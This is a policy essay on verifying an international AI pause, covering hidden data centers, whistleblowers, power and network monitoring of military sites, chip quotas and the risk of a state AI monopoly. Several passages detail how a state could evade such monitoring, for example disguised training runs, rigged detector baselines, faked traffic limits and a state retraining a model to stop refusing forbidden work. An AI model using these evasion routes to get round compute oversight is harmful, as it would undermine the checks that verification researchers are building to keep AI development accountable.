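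Scher and Thiergart advise against relying on a treaty right to enter every data center above a certain size, including those on military bases. More than 80 percent of the electricity that data centers used in 2024 went to work other than AI, so inspectors would be asking to enter many sites that run classified networks and have no AI chips. They might also miss important sites below the size threshold. A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to detect it reliably. Developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites, as Google has already done with Gemini models, so twenty sites of 5,000 chips could eventually do the work of one site with 100,000.

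Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves, with satellites as a supplement. This makes particular sense for military programs, because an army can supply its own land, guards and electricity, but no army makes its own frontier chips. It has to get them from the same few factories as everyone else, unless it already had them before the agreement.

Some people have suggested that a state could hide a data center under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether such a data center could hold 100,000 H100-equivalents. Microsoft kept 864 servers in a steel capsule off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020, and fewer than 1 percent failed. A Chinese company now runs commercial capsules off Hainan. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 75 to 100 capsules of about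 2 megawatts each, but power and cooling would still be manageable.

Maintenance would be the main obstacle to running a secret data center in a sealed capsule on the seabed. When Meta trained a version of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100 chips, the run suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about every half hour. Technicians fix many such faults by cleaning or replugging a cable, which they could not do inside the capsule. A state could install a lot of spare equipment instead, but the run would cost more and take longer.

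Verifiers would be most likely to discover the project while the state was building or servicing it. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which takes similar skills to building the capsules, and about 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables. Satellites can monitor both the shipyards and the ships. Once the data center was running, its heat would usually disperse before reaching the surface. Underwater microphones would have to be within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, which would put them inside the suspected state's territorial waters, so the treaty would need to provide for them.

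Teague and colleagues conclude that underwater data centers are possible but an unlikely way to break a treaty, since underground sites and ordinary industrial buildings would be much more practical. They still want intelligence agencies to follow the technology. Their conclusion is a reason to worry less about the seabed, but not about hidden data centers in general, because it assumes that there are easier places to hide one.

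### Whistleblowers, interviews and search warrants

Building a data center takes electricians, cooling engineers, equipment dealers and guards as well as AI researchers. Any of them could reveal an undeclared site, and Scher and colleagues expect some would. They reason that governments would sign a strict agreement only if fear of AI were already widespread, so some people working on a secret program would share that fear.

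*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures for checking that nobody is doing forbidden research. Eight are for finding covert projects, and Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the most effective of these. Both are well established and could start without new technology.

Whistleblowers would need a secure and anonymous way to make contact, and a reason to take the risk. Scher models rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A pause treaty would probably not produce fines to share, so its members would have to fund the rewards themselves. They could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter more than legal protection at home for people reporting a state program, because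 their own government would be breaking the treaty.

The chance of a leak depends heavily on the number of insiders. Suppose each insider has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting the program in a given year. The chance that at least one reports it that year is 63 percent with 1,000 insiders and just under 10 percent with 100. Each insider's chance could be far lower in a closed society. The Soviet biological weapons program, for example, violated the Biological Weapons Convention for fourteen years before its first senior defector.

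A pause treaty could let inspectors interview leading AI researchers and the officials responsible for them, without waiting for anyone to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention already lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit. Inspectors might use inconsistent answers to decide where to look next. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. However, if that government were running a secret program, it would be overseeing an interview about its own violation.

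Lie detectors would add little for now. The CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, but scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. Scher favors funding research into better methods and using even weak results, but only as a reason to investigate further.

Search warrants could produce stronger evidence, because researchers tend to keep notes, code and records of their experiments. Domestic police might warn the suspects or decline to search, while foreign police might abuse their access. Scher therefore proposes that an international judge accepted by the host country issue the warrants. An army would presumably resist a search of its computers as strongly as any other inspection, and the warrants might go unused, as challenge inspections have.

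National leaders could make secret programs harder to staff. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activity outside the agency's legal charter. A president or party leader could likewise announce that taking part in forbidden AI work is a serious offense, even under orders. An engineer recruited into a secret project could then no longer assume that the work was authorized, though the announcement would not prove that the country was complying.

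Governments could also run sting operations, in which agents pose as recruiters for a secret project or as buyers of chips. Stings would probably work better against private groups than against a foreign army, which would recruit from its own ranks. To find state programs, intelligence services would have to rely mostly on informants, intercepted messages, and records of hiring and payments. Nuclear treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START let each side monitor the other with its own "national technical means", such as satellites, and forbade interference with them. An AI treaty could include the same clause.

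*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence as three separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own. It calls the effectiveness of all three unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those accomplices can lie. Other states may find it hard to judge intelligence that an agency will not fully share.

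### Research that needs only eight chips

Enforcing a treaty's limits on AI research would be harder than finding data centers, because much of the research needs very little equipment.

Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of the advances with less than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. Eight H100s would take less than four days to perform that much computation at 40 percent utilization. They draw about 10 kilowatts, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. A research group could also own one legally under the draft by Scher and colleagues, which would leave clusters up to twice that size unmonitored.

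But a method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large one. Developers say this happens often, and Scher cites research showing that several of the most important advances help by different amounts at different scales. A secret group with eight chips could produce many promising ideas without knowing which would improve a frontier model. To find out, it would need larger experiments, which are easier to detect.

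Verifiers could look for secret research by reviewing the code of training runs in declared data centers. If a run used a useful method that was unknown when the pause began, someone must have developed it since, perhaps illegally. A state with a small secret laboratory could not then test its discoveries on the largest clusters without attracting attention. The review could not stop the state from using those discoveries in a hidden data center.

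Known AI companies would be easier to watch than secret groups. They could register their research plans in advance. An AI system could search their code for forbidden work and report only suspicious findings, which would protect trade secrets. Full-time auditors could work on their premises, as US government inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Outside testers could check whether a company's models had improved more than the permitted work would explain. These measures would work for a military laboratory only if the state had declared it.

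A ban would discourage much of the research even where nobody could detect violations. Investors would leave, and most scientists would not risk prison for work they could never publish. Scher guesses that the effort going into frontier research would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. A state program would be the most likely exception, since a government can promise its researchers money and immunity from prosecution.

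### AI systems as researchers

Secret AI research has so far needed both chips and skilled people, but Scher argues that it will need only chips once AI systems can do the research themselves. The leading companies were already automating parts of the work by June 2026, and Scher expected that AI might do a large share or all of it by the time an agreement took effect.

If AI models did most of the research in a hidden data center, detection methods that rely on people would be weaker. A program with twenty human employees would have only a 2 percent chance of a leak each year, assuming each employee had a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of leaking. Verifiers could not track AI researchers through job changes or offer them asylum. A state could also make as many copies of a capable model as its chips could run, whereas human experts are scarce.

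AI systems that are better at research would also make hidden clusters more dangerous by speeding up algorithmic progress. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of this research, even if training runs don't get much larger. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year instead of threefold, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in two years. A cluster of 10,000 chips could then train it in three days.

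In some ways, AI systems are easier to supervise than human researchers. There are serious legal and moral objections to reading everything a human researcher writes, and fewer to reading everything an AI system produces. On monitored chips, automated filters could check users' questions and the model's answers for forbidden research. Verifiers could also allow those chips to run only approved models. Both measures need further development, because users may disguise their requests and nobody can yet prove that a model is incapable of a given task.

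Scher and Thiergart suggest designing AI models to refuse work that violates an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of research, but may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. A state with a copy of the model could also try to train it to stop refusing.

The most direct remedy is to stop capable models from spreading. A secret program would need unmonitored chips and a copy of a model good enough to do the research. Companies could guard their models better, but Scher doubts that corporate security would stop a determined state. The United States and China would not need to steal a model, since each has its own developers. Hidden chips would therefore be the main thing to look for in those two countries, and Scher calls secret data centers the most difficult challenge.

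### How much confidence a search could give

Published assessments of AI verification are often hopeful. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisory board, argues that compute is detectable because large-scale AI development takes up large buildings that use a lot of power. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford, suggests that within a few years states could verify AI work in data centers. Scher and Thiergart think verifying many agreements is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it enough to give each other physical access.

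Much of this optimism rests on verification methods for known data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten found the same emphasis in the eight proposals they compared, two of which contained no measures for detecting hidden capacity. A state that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it, so Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 40 percent at hidden ones, Norland would build a hidden site, and the whole system would be about 40 percent effective.

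Several weak detection methods can add up to a strong one. If satellites, chip records and informants each had a 30 percent chance of exposing a hidden site, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 66 percent. The failures might not be independent, however, since a state that kept its workers from talking would probably also be careful about its purchases.

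A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would have about half a percent of the world's supply, so a secret program using it would do research much more slowly than the whole industry did before the pause. The program could still get ahead of its competitors, because they would have stopped their research. How long that took would depend on how good the program's methods and AI researchers were at the start.

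The enforcing states might also decide not to cheat. A government that signed because it feared an uncontrollable AI would have some reason not to build one in secret, and getting caught could end the agreement that was restraining its rival. This argument is weaker for a government that signed under pressure, or whose generals did not share its fears.

At present, a search would probably find a site with 100,000 chips, might find one with 10,000, and would be unlikely to find a laboratory with eight chips. Past secret weapons programs took between four and about twenty-one years to confirm, which would be far too slow for an AI pause. Governments could improve their chances by starting to register chips before they agree on a pause, because verifiers may later have to find every chip that goes to an unknown owner in the meantime.

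## Checking declared military data centers without exposing secrets

Once a state declares a military data center, its rivals know where it is, but they still have to learn what its chips are doing. Suppose Norland declares a site with 10,000 H100s, where its intelligence service uses a model from before the pause to translate intercepted messages. Sudland wants to be sure that nobody is also training a new model there. Running at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed, the chips could reach the 10^24 FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft in three days.

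Sudland could check compliance without reading the intercepts. Training a model and running one produce different patterns of electricity use and network traffic at a site, and machines could examine a sample of the work and report only whether it complied. Researchers have tested parts of such a system, but only on a few chips at a time.

### Counting and sealing the chips

Inspectors would begin by counting the chips, sealing the servers and installing cameras. Scher and Thiergart think governments could do this immediately, since it requires physical access but no new technology. Sudland could use the count to calculate the most that the site could compute, which for 10,000 H100s is about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The count doesn't show how Norland uses that capacity, so it would establish compliance only for a site too small to break the rules.

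Norland would reveal how much computing capacity its intelligence service has. Foreign inspectors would also see the building, although managed access would let Norland cover equipment unrelated to the chips.

The count could go out of date if Norland later brought in more chips or replaced the sealed servers. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working draft from MIRI, uses seals only as an extra precaution, because nobody can yet guarantee that a seal would reveal tampering by a capable state. The draft therefore adds guards, monitoring of everyone who enters and every device they touch, and random hardware inspections. Norland might worry that Sudland would recruit the inspectors as spies, so it could insist on teams from diverse backgrounds whose members watch each other.

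### Measuring power and network traffic

A chip draws current differently when it trains a model than when it answers questions. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The detection software learned only what permitted work looked like and flagged everything else, so it needed no examples of cheating. In the main test, Kimpson alternated permitted work with 188 bursts of training that lasted from five seconds to four minutes. The software detected every burst, usually within a few seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

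Earlier detectors learned from examples of both training and permitted work. Kimpson cites two from 2026, by Gargiulo and Kulp and by Rahman and Tajdari, which were right 97 and 98 percent of the time. But when operators used a disguise that was not in the examples, the detection rate sometimes fell below 50 percent.

The newer method depends on an honest recording of permitted work, but Norland would control the software while Sudland made that recording. Kimpson tested what would happen if the host cheated at this stage. Adding a minute and a half of training to the 28 minutes of data that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one kind of disguised training. The detector still caught undisguised training and raised no alarms on permitted work, so a simple test would not have revealed the tampering.

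The experiment used one chip and a small model, and the operator did not adapt its tricks to the detector. If all 10,000 chips at Norland's site produced false alarms at the same rate as Kimpson's chip, inspectors would get about 27,000 a day. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would trigger alarms on many chips at once, but they might then miss a small run.

Sudland could tell from live power readings when Norland's intelligence service was busiest, perhaps just before an attack. Norland could reduce this risk by keeping the readings on site and having the sensors send out only alarms.

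Network traffic offers a simpler test. To train a large model, developers usually divide the data among many groups of chips, which must constantly exchange gradients, or corrections to the model's parameters. Groups that only answer questions exchange little data with each other. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest fast connections within a group of, for example, 128 chips, and very slow ones between groups.

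In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured traffic between two servers with four chips in total. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes a second. They propose a limit of 1 megabyte a second. Generating images sent about 700 kilobytes a second, close to the limit but below it. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 produces about 1.3 terabytes of gradients at every training step, and steps typically take around ten seconds. At 1 megabyte a second, sending the gradients for a single step would take more than two weeks.

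They also tried a training method called DiLoCo, in which each server works alone for 500 steps before sharing its results. This reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but the bursts were still 150 to 200 times the proposed limit and easy to spot.

Norland would risk little with a traffic limit, because Sudland would learn only how much data moved. But the prototype ran entirely in software on the host's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin call it trivial to fake. Loading a permitted model also exceeds the limit, so inspectors would have to allow exceptions. Some training methods, such as reinforcement learning, need far less communication, because the model spends much of its time generating answers and only occasionally receives corrections.

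The limit also does not prevent training within a group. A group of 128 H100s could perform 10^24 FLOP in about seven and a half months, and Norland's site would have 78 such groups.

### Logging workloads and rerunning a sample

Power and traffic readings can show that a workload resembles training, but to establish what it was, Sudland would need records that Norland could not alter afterwards.

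In Cankaya's design, an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two fused glass fibers, copies everything that enters or leaves the servers to a network tap. The tap turns each stretch of traffic into a short code called a hash. The same data always produces the same hash, any change to the data produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. Sudland receives only the hashes. Norland keeps the traffic and writes a log of what each stretch contained. If Norland later replaced an incriminating record with an innocent one, the new record would not match the hash Sudland holds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system based on the same principle.

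Sudland learns from the hashes roughly how much traffic there is and when. Norland would mainly worry that a rigged tap could smuggle out secrets, perhaps through tiny variations in the timing of its signals. Norland would therefore receive a copy of everything the tap sent and recalculate the hashes itself. It would also pass the signals through its own equipment to remove any hidden timing pattern. Sudland's device would get a copy of the result to confirm that Norland had not changed the hashes.

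The log would be incomplete if data left by a route without a tap. Cankaya would tap only the servers' outside connections, because the links among the chips carry much more data and cost more to monitor. A training run whose results stayed inside the servers might therefore not appear in the log, so the design includes optional checks of the chips' memory.

Next, Sudland picks some of the hashes at random, and Norland brings the corresponding records into a sealed room at its own site. Each country has a computer there that it trusts. Both computers confirm that the records match the hashes, run the declared model on the recorded input, and compare the output with the recorded output. The computers release a result only if their findings match.

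The design uses two computers because neither country could be sure of the other's chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by altering only the chemical impurities in its silicon, a change that is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that rerunning work would require computers both sides trusted, which they called "a tall order." Cankaya's design avoids that requirement, but each country would still have to secure its own computer.

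Computers may also get slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers in a different order. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way for customers to check commercial AI providers that accepts results within a small tolerance and divides a training run into blocks that many machines can check in parallel. A wider tolerance would cause fewer false alarms but give a dishonest operator more room to alter the work.

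This stage would be the riskiest for Norland, because real intercepts would pass through a computer that Sudland had supplied. Norland's intelligence service would probably ask to withhold the most sensitive records. But if withholding a record had no consequences, Norland could also withhold evidence of a violation. In Cankaya's design, a missing record counts as a failed check.

### How many workloads to check

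If a fraction *f* of the logged workloads breaks the rules and Sudland checks *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one violation is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

| Share of logged workloads in violation | 300 checks | 3,000 checks | 30,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A useful rule of thumb is that a 95 percent chance takes about 3/*f* checks, however long the log is.

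At Norland's site, each workload could be one chip-hour, the work of one chip for one hour. The site's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 694,000 chip-hours, or 9.6 percent of the month's total, so Sudland would have a 95 percent chance of catching it with 30 checks. If Norland spread the same run over a year, its share of the log would fall to 0.8 percent, and Sudland would need about 380 checks during the year for the same chance.

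In the draft by Scher and colleagues, monitoring begins at 10^22 FLOP. A run of that size would be less than 0.1 percent of the month's work, and catching it with the same probability would take about 3,100 checks. Those checks would require only about as much computing as four H100s do in a month, although rerunning a large model would in practice require a bigger machine.

These figures apply only if a rerun always detects a violation. If it did so only half the time, Sudland would need about twice as many checks.

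The formula also assumes that the violations are in the log. Suppose Norland uses 10 percent of its chip-hours for secret training and logs only the translation work. Then none of the logged workloads is a violation, so *f* is zero, and the chance of catching Norland is zero even if Sudland checks the entire log.

Sudland therefore has to compare the log with everything the chips could have done, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Sudland starts with the total chip-hours, subtracts the verified work and the time when power readings showed idle chips, and checks whether enough remains for a violation. Measurement errors limit what this check can detect. One current project aims to estimate computation from power use with an error of at most 10 percent. At Norland's site, a consistent error of that size could hide the work of 1,000 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days.

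Norland could also exaggerate how long its honest work took and use the spare time for training. To catch this, Sudland would need to know how fast the work could run on those chips. Baker and colleagues list such estimates among the problems researchers still have to solve.

### Reporting only the result

If all the sampled work complies, Sudland's report might contain only the hashes it asked about. If some records look suspicious, the report could identify them by hash without revealing their contents. The sealed room would serve the same purpose as an information barrier in a warhead inspection.

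Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a secret. A program presented as a check for signs of training could instead test whether Norland's intercepts mentioned a particular Sudland submarine. Norland should therefore inspect and approve every program before it runs. Sudland could also rig its computer to leak information by using faults as signals. Cankaya proposes that the parties agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if the computer exceeds it.

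A failed check would not prove that Norland had cheated, because a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in the computer's memory could also cause one. An agreement could collapse if Sudland treated every fault as a violation, but it would not deter cheating if Norland could always blame the equipment. Cankaya wants the parties to measure in tests how often honest errors occur and agree beforehand on the steps of an investigation. The draft does not specify those steps. At a military site, the last step would probably be showing someone the original data, which the system is meant to keep secret.

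Cryptography may eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. As Lawfare explains, one party can run an agreed program on private data and prove the result correct without revealing the data. Cankaya would adopt such proofs once they are practical, but does not rely on them for the first version.

### How ready the tools are

The simplest tools are the closest to use, but they either leave gaps or cost the army its chips.

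| Tools | Stage reached | Main drawback at a military site |
|---|---|---|
| Functions built into chips | Available commercially for limited uses | The rival has to trust the chip's manufacturer |
| Devices attached outside chips | Pilots on single racks and servers | Secret data has to pass through a rival's equipment |
| Limits on connections | Small prototypes | Training within a group remains possible |
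| Verified shutdown | Usable now | The army cannot use the chips |

Nvidia's H100 can run a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner can't look into, and certify which program it ran. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this protection did not yet cover jobs that run on several chips at once, as frontier training does. China would also have to believe that the US government had not made Nvidia weaken the protection, and the United States would need the same assurance about Huawei's chips.

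External devices avoid some of this dependence on the manufacturer, and engineers can add them to existing chips. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with rerunning on a rack of H200s. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip, record the chip's memory and control which other chips it could communicate with. A sealed case could destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years.

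Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes what may be the most realistic test of a whole verification system. The company is fitting two servers, with a total of sixteen H100 chips, with devices meant to show where the chips are, what work they do and which model they run. A government-funded research institute will try to defeat the system using attacks it chooses and does not show the company beforehand. The results will be public even if they are bad. Lucid says that this is not a "treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody knows how to extend it to 100,000 chips.

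Lucid Computing also cites a status report by Amodo, which found good progress on the algorithms for rerunning work but much less on the rest of the system. The report rated the security of the rerunning machines, the correct installation of taps and physical security as "not on track." Nobody had yet begun systematic attacks on a rerunning system. A military site would depend on these parts more than a commercial one would, because the intelligence agencies of both the host and the inspectors would be trying to defeat them.

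These results fit the more cautious earlier forecasts. Baker and colleagues expected that states could probably get around both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers made substantial progress. The more hopeful forecast in *Verification for International AI Governance* depended on a serious effort to install new monitoring hardware and set up a data center that both sides had verified. Scher and Thiergart propose using human inspectors to make up for missing technology, which helps less where armies keep inspectors out.

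An army that only ran old models would be easier to check than one that wanted to train new ones. Sudland would mainly need to know that Norland was running an approved model and nothing else. Participants in the *AViD Workshop 2026* thought current methods could prove which version of a model is running.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* proposes a data center design that would suit these checks. The site would have fixed software, few outside connections, and links that physically carry data in only one direction. RAND recommends the design for national security work and thinks builders could use it today. It is meant to protect models and data, but a site with few connections would also need few taps to monitor its traffic.

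If no verification method is good enough, Norland could switch the chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as the fallback for hardware that inspectors can't otherwise verify, and propose that inspectors continuously confirm it stays off. Sudland would learn nothing about Norland's intelligence work, because the chips would be idle. The check could fail if Norland secretly restored the power or moved the chips, but a power meter and a camera would make both difficult.

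### Full inclusion, a quota or exclusion

An agreement could monitor all military data centers, exempt them all, or allow each army a fixed number of unmonitored chips. The table shows the most training an army could do under each policy without the inspectors' knowledge, if its chips ran all year at 40 percent utilization. The figures for full inclusion assume that all 10,000 of Norland's chips are monitored and that Norland exploits every gap in the compute accounting.

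| Policy | Chips available for secret training | FLOP in a year | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inclusion, 1% of the work unexplained | 100 | 1.3 × 10^24 | 9.5 months |
| Full inclusion, 10% unexplained | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days |
| Quota of 1,000 chips | 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 29 days |
| Quota of 10,000 chips | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 3 days |
| Exclusion, army with 100,000 chips | 100,000 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 7 hours |
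| Exclusion, army with 1 million chips | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^28 | 42 minutes |

Excluding military data centers from all monitoring would defeat the pause, because nothing would limit how many chips an army acquired. AI companies would have idle chips to sell, and any chip that entered a military base would no longer be monitored.

If measurements are crude, full inclusion would allow as much secret training as a quota of 1,000 chips. It would still be stricter, because Norland would have to exploit the measurement errors without triggering the power and traffic alarms, and anyone who found out could report a violation. Under a quota, Norland could use all 1,000 chips openly and hide only the work done on them.

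A chip quota small enough to keep an army below the training limit of 10^24 FLOP would be of little use to it. About 80 H100s could reach that limit in a year at 40 percent utilization, or about 32 if they ran as fast as Scher and colleagues assume. The quota would have to be even smaller if the pause lasted longer than a year, since the army could continue the same run. Eighty chips might serve one intelligence unit, but not a whole army that used AI every day. A quota of 10,000 chips would be far more useful, but would allow more than a hundred times the training limit in a year.

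Negotiators could make a larger quota safer by requiring the chips to be split into small, disconnected groups. If Norland kept its 10,000 chips in 625 separate groups of sixteen, each group would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Inspectors could check the walls and cables without seeing any data. But soldiers could train a model across groups by carrying disks between them, since a method like DiLoCo needs to share results only occasionally. The groups could also run copies of existing models to do forbidden research.

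Sudland would also have to make sure that Norland, with a quota of 1,000 chips, was not secretly running 5,000. If inspectors could not enter the building, they could count chips on delivery and limit the power supply. A 1-megawatt line would power about 1,000 H100s and their cooling. Norland would have to agree not to install generators, and Sudland could use satellites to watch for extra cooling equipment.

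A larger unmonitored stock might be tolerable if AI were still advancing under supervision elsewhere. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) summarizes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, under which the United States and China would put at least 98.5 percent of their chips in data centers that both could audit. The group calculates that if China hid the other 1.5 percent of its chips and used them to train the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

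Giving each army a quota of 1.5 percent of its country's chips might be more dangerous under a strict pause than the same proportion would be under Plan A. Plan A lets companies keep training better models under a shared and rising limit, so a hidden project would have to compete with rivals that would not be improving during a strict pause. The AI Futures Project's estimate is therefore too optimistic a guide to what a quota would do under a complete halt.

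The agreement could start with a small quota and expand monitoring as the tools improved. For example, Norland might keep 50 chips entirely private and run its translation model on 2,000 others, with power sensors and traffic limits. It would switch off the remaining 7,950 under inspectors' supervision. It could turn more of them back on as it let Sudland check more of the work, which would give Norland's army a reason to want better verification.

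## How a pause could leave governments with a monopoly

Unmonitored military chips would threaten a country's own citizens as well as its rivals. If a pause stopped companies while the country's army kept training better models, the government would eventually have AI that nobody else in the country could match. Some opponents of a pause fear this concentration of power more than continued AI development.

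### The argument and who makes it

The argument that a pause would lead to a state monopoly needs four premises:

1. The pause stops private developers.
2. State programs continue, under an exemption or in secret.
3. Those programs can get enough chips, staff and models to move ahead.
4. Nobody outside the government can check what they are doing.

Critics of a pause usually argue for some of these premises but not all four. In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose expects governments to refuse a pause or to sign one "while covertly continuing AI research," because the economic and military rewards would be so large. Belrose thinks that if they did agree, the global authority needed to enforce the pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Belrose doesn't discuss military exemptions and leaves most of the argument about tyranny to other writers.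 One of them, Matthew Barnett, warns in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that a temporary moratorium could become an indefinite ban. The length of a pause matters because a lead that is harmless after six months could be decisive after ten years.

The Internet Governance Project, a group of internet policy researchers, supports the premises that state programs would continue during a pause and that checks on them would be missing. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), it argues that every state would have a strong incentive to defect and that none would be eager to let foreigners inspect its most advanced hardware and software. It concludes that a global pause is not viable.

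The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes jointly audited data centers. A July 2026 critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has detailed rules for companies but no procedure to bind the two governments when they decide what to allow. The plan would also let governments tap the data centers' traffic as readable text, at a time when most of the economy might depend on AI.

Plan A includes some privacy protections. Providers would keep no record of users' questions on up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, and would give a weaker, probabilistic guarantee on up to 100 million. But the plan envisages as many as 100 billion H100-equivalents with no such guarantee, and the critic sees nothing to stop either government from dropping the privacy rules. This would give governments control over what companies could build and let them see what everybody did with it, though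 it would not be a state monopoly, since companies would still have frontier models.

Another of Belrose's predictions counts against a lasting monopoly. Most pause proposals in 2023 left chip development alone, and Belrose expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every two and a half years, a sixteenfold increase in ten years. At that rate, a cluster of sixteen H100s that cost $500,000 in 2025 would cost about $31,000 in 2035. Illegal private laboratories would find it easier each year to catch up with the state. A government could keep its monopoly for long only if it also controlled chips, as the stricter pause proposals would.

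### The American atomic monopoly, 1946–1954

The United States has had a legal state monopoly on a dangerous technology before. President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946, seven weeks after Baruch presented his plan for international control. The act created an Atomic Energy Commission with five civilian members and gave it ownership of all the fissionable material in the country and nearly every plant that could produce it. No company could own a power reactor or the fuel for one, and nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for making atomic weapons or the material for them.

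Private organizations did most of the work under the US government's nuclear monopoly. General Electric ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos laboratory, both under contract. An AI monopoly could work the same way, with today's companies training models that only the government was allowed to use.

The act also created a category of secrets called restricted data, which covered all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it for power until the commission released it. Lawyers later described this information as "born secret," because the rule applied even to an idea that a private scientist had without government help. People who passed restricted data to a foreign power in order to harm the United States could face the death penalty. The act also ended most nuclear cooperation with Britain, whose scientists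 had helped to build the bomb, and Britain decided in January 1947 to make its own.

Secrecy made the program hard to supervise. The number of bombs was so sensitive that in April 1947 the commission left it out of a written report to Truman and told him in person. Officials also used secrecy to protect themselves. That same month, a commission memorandum ordered staff not to release documents about experiments on humans that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." During and just after the war, doctors working for the atomic program had injected hospital patients with plutonium, in most cases without their informed consent. A special committee of Congress had wide powers over the commission, but its members could not tell voters much of what they learned.

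Congress loosened the government's monopoly in August 1954. By then the Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs, so secrecy no longer kept the United States the only country with the bomb. Nuclear power also looked practical, and American companies wanted to build reactors before foreign competitors took the market. The new act let companies own reactors under license and let the government share more information with allies. The government kept its monopoly on weapons, and it owned all the reactor fuel until 1964.

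Foreign competition and commercial interest did more to open the atomic industry than complaints about state power. A government monopoly on AI might face less foreign competition, because a pause that held would stop other countries too. The commercial pressure would be much stronger, since AI already had more than a billion users in 2026, while nobody was selling atomic power in 1946. The American government had also paid for the whole atomic industry, so it could reserve the industry for itself without taking much from anyone. To do the same with AI, it would have to buy or seize companies' chips and models, or order the companies to work for it.

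### Washington's orders to Anthropic

In 2026 the US government showed how much pressure it could put on an AI company without any new law. On June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order covering its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using the models in the United States or abroad. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all customers.

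The order did not explain the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had only seen this method used to find minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute.

Two weeks later, the Commerce Department let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). These were a small group of American cybersecurity firms, according to DW. The department lifted the controls on June 30. In exchange, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and tell the government about malicious activity, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026). The department said it could reimpose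 the controls. Also in June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

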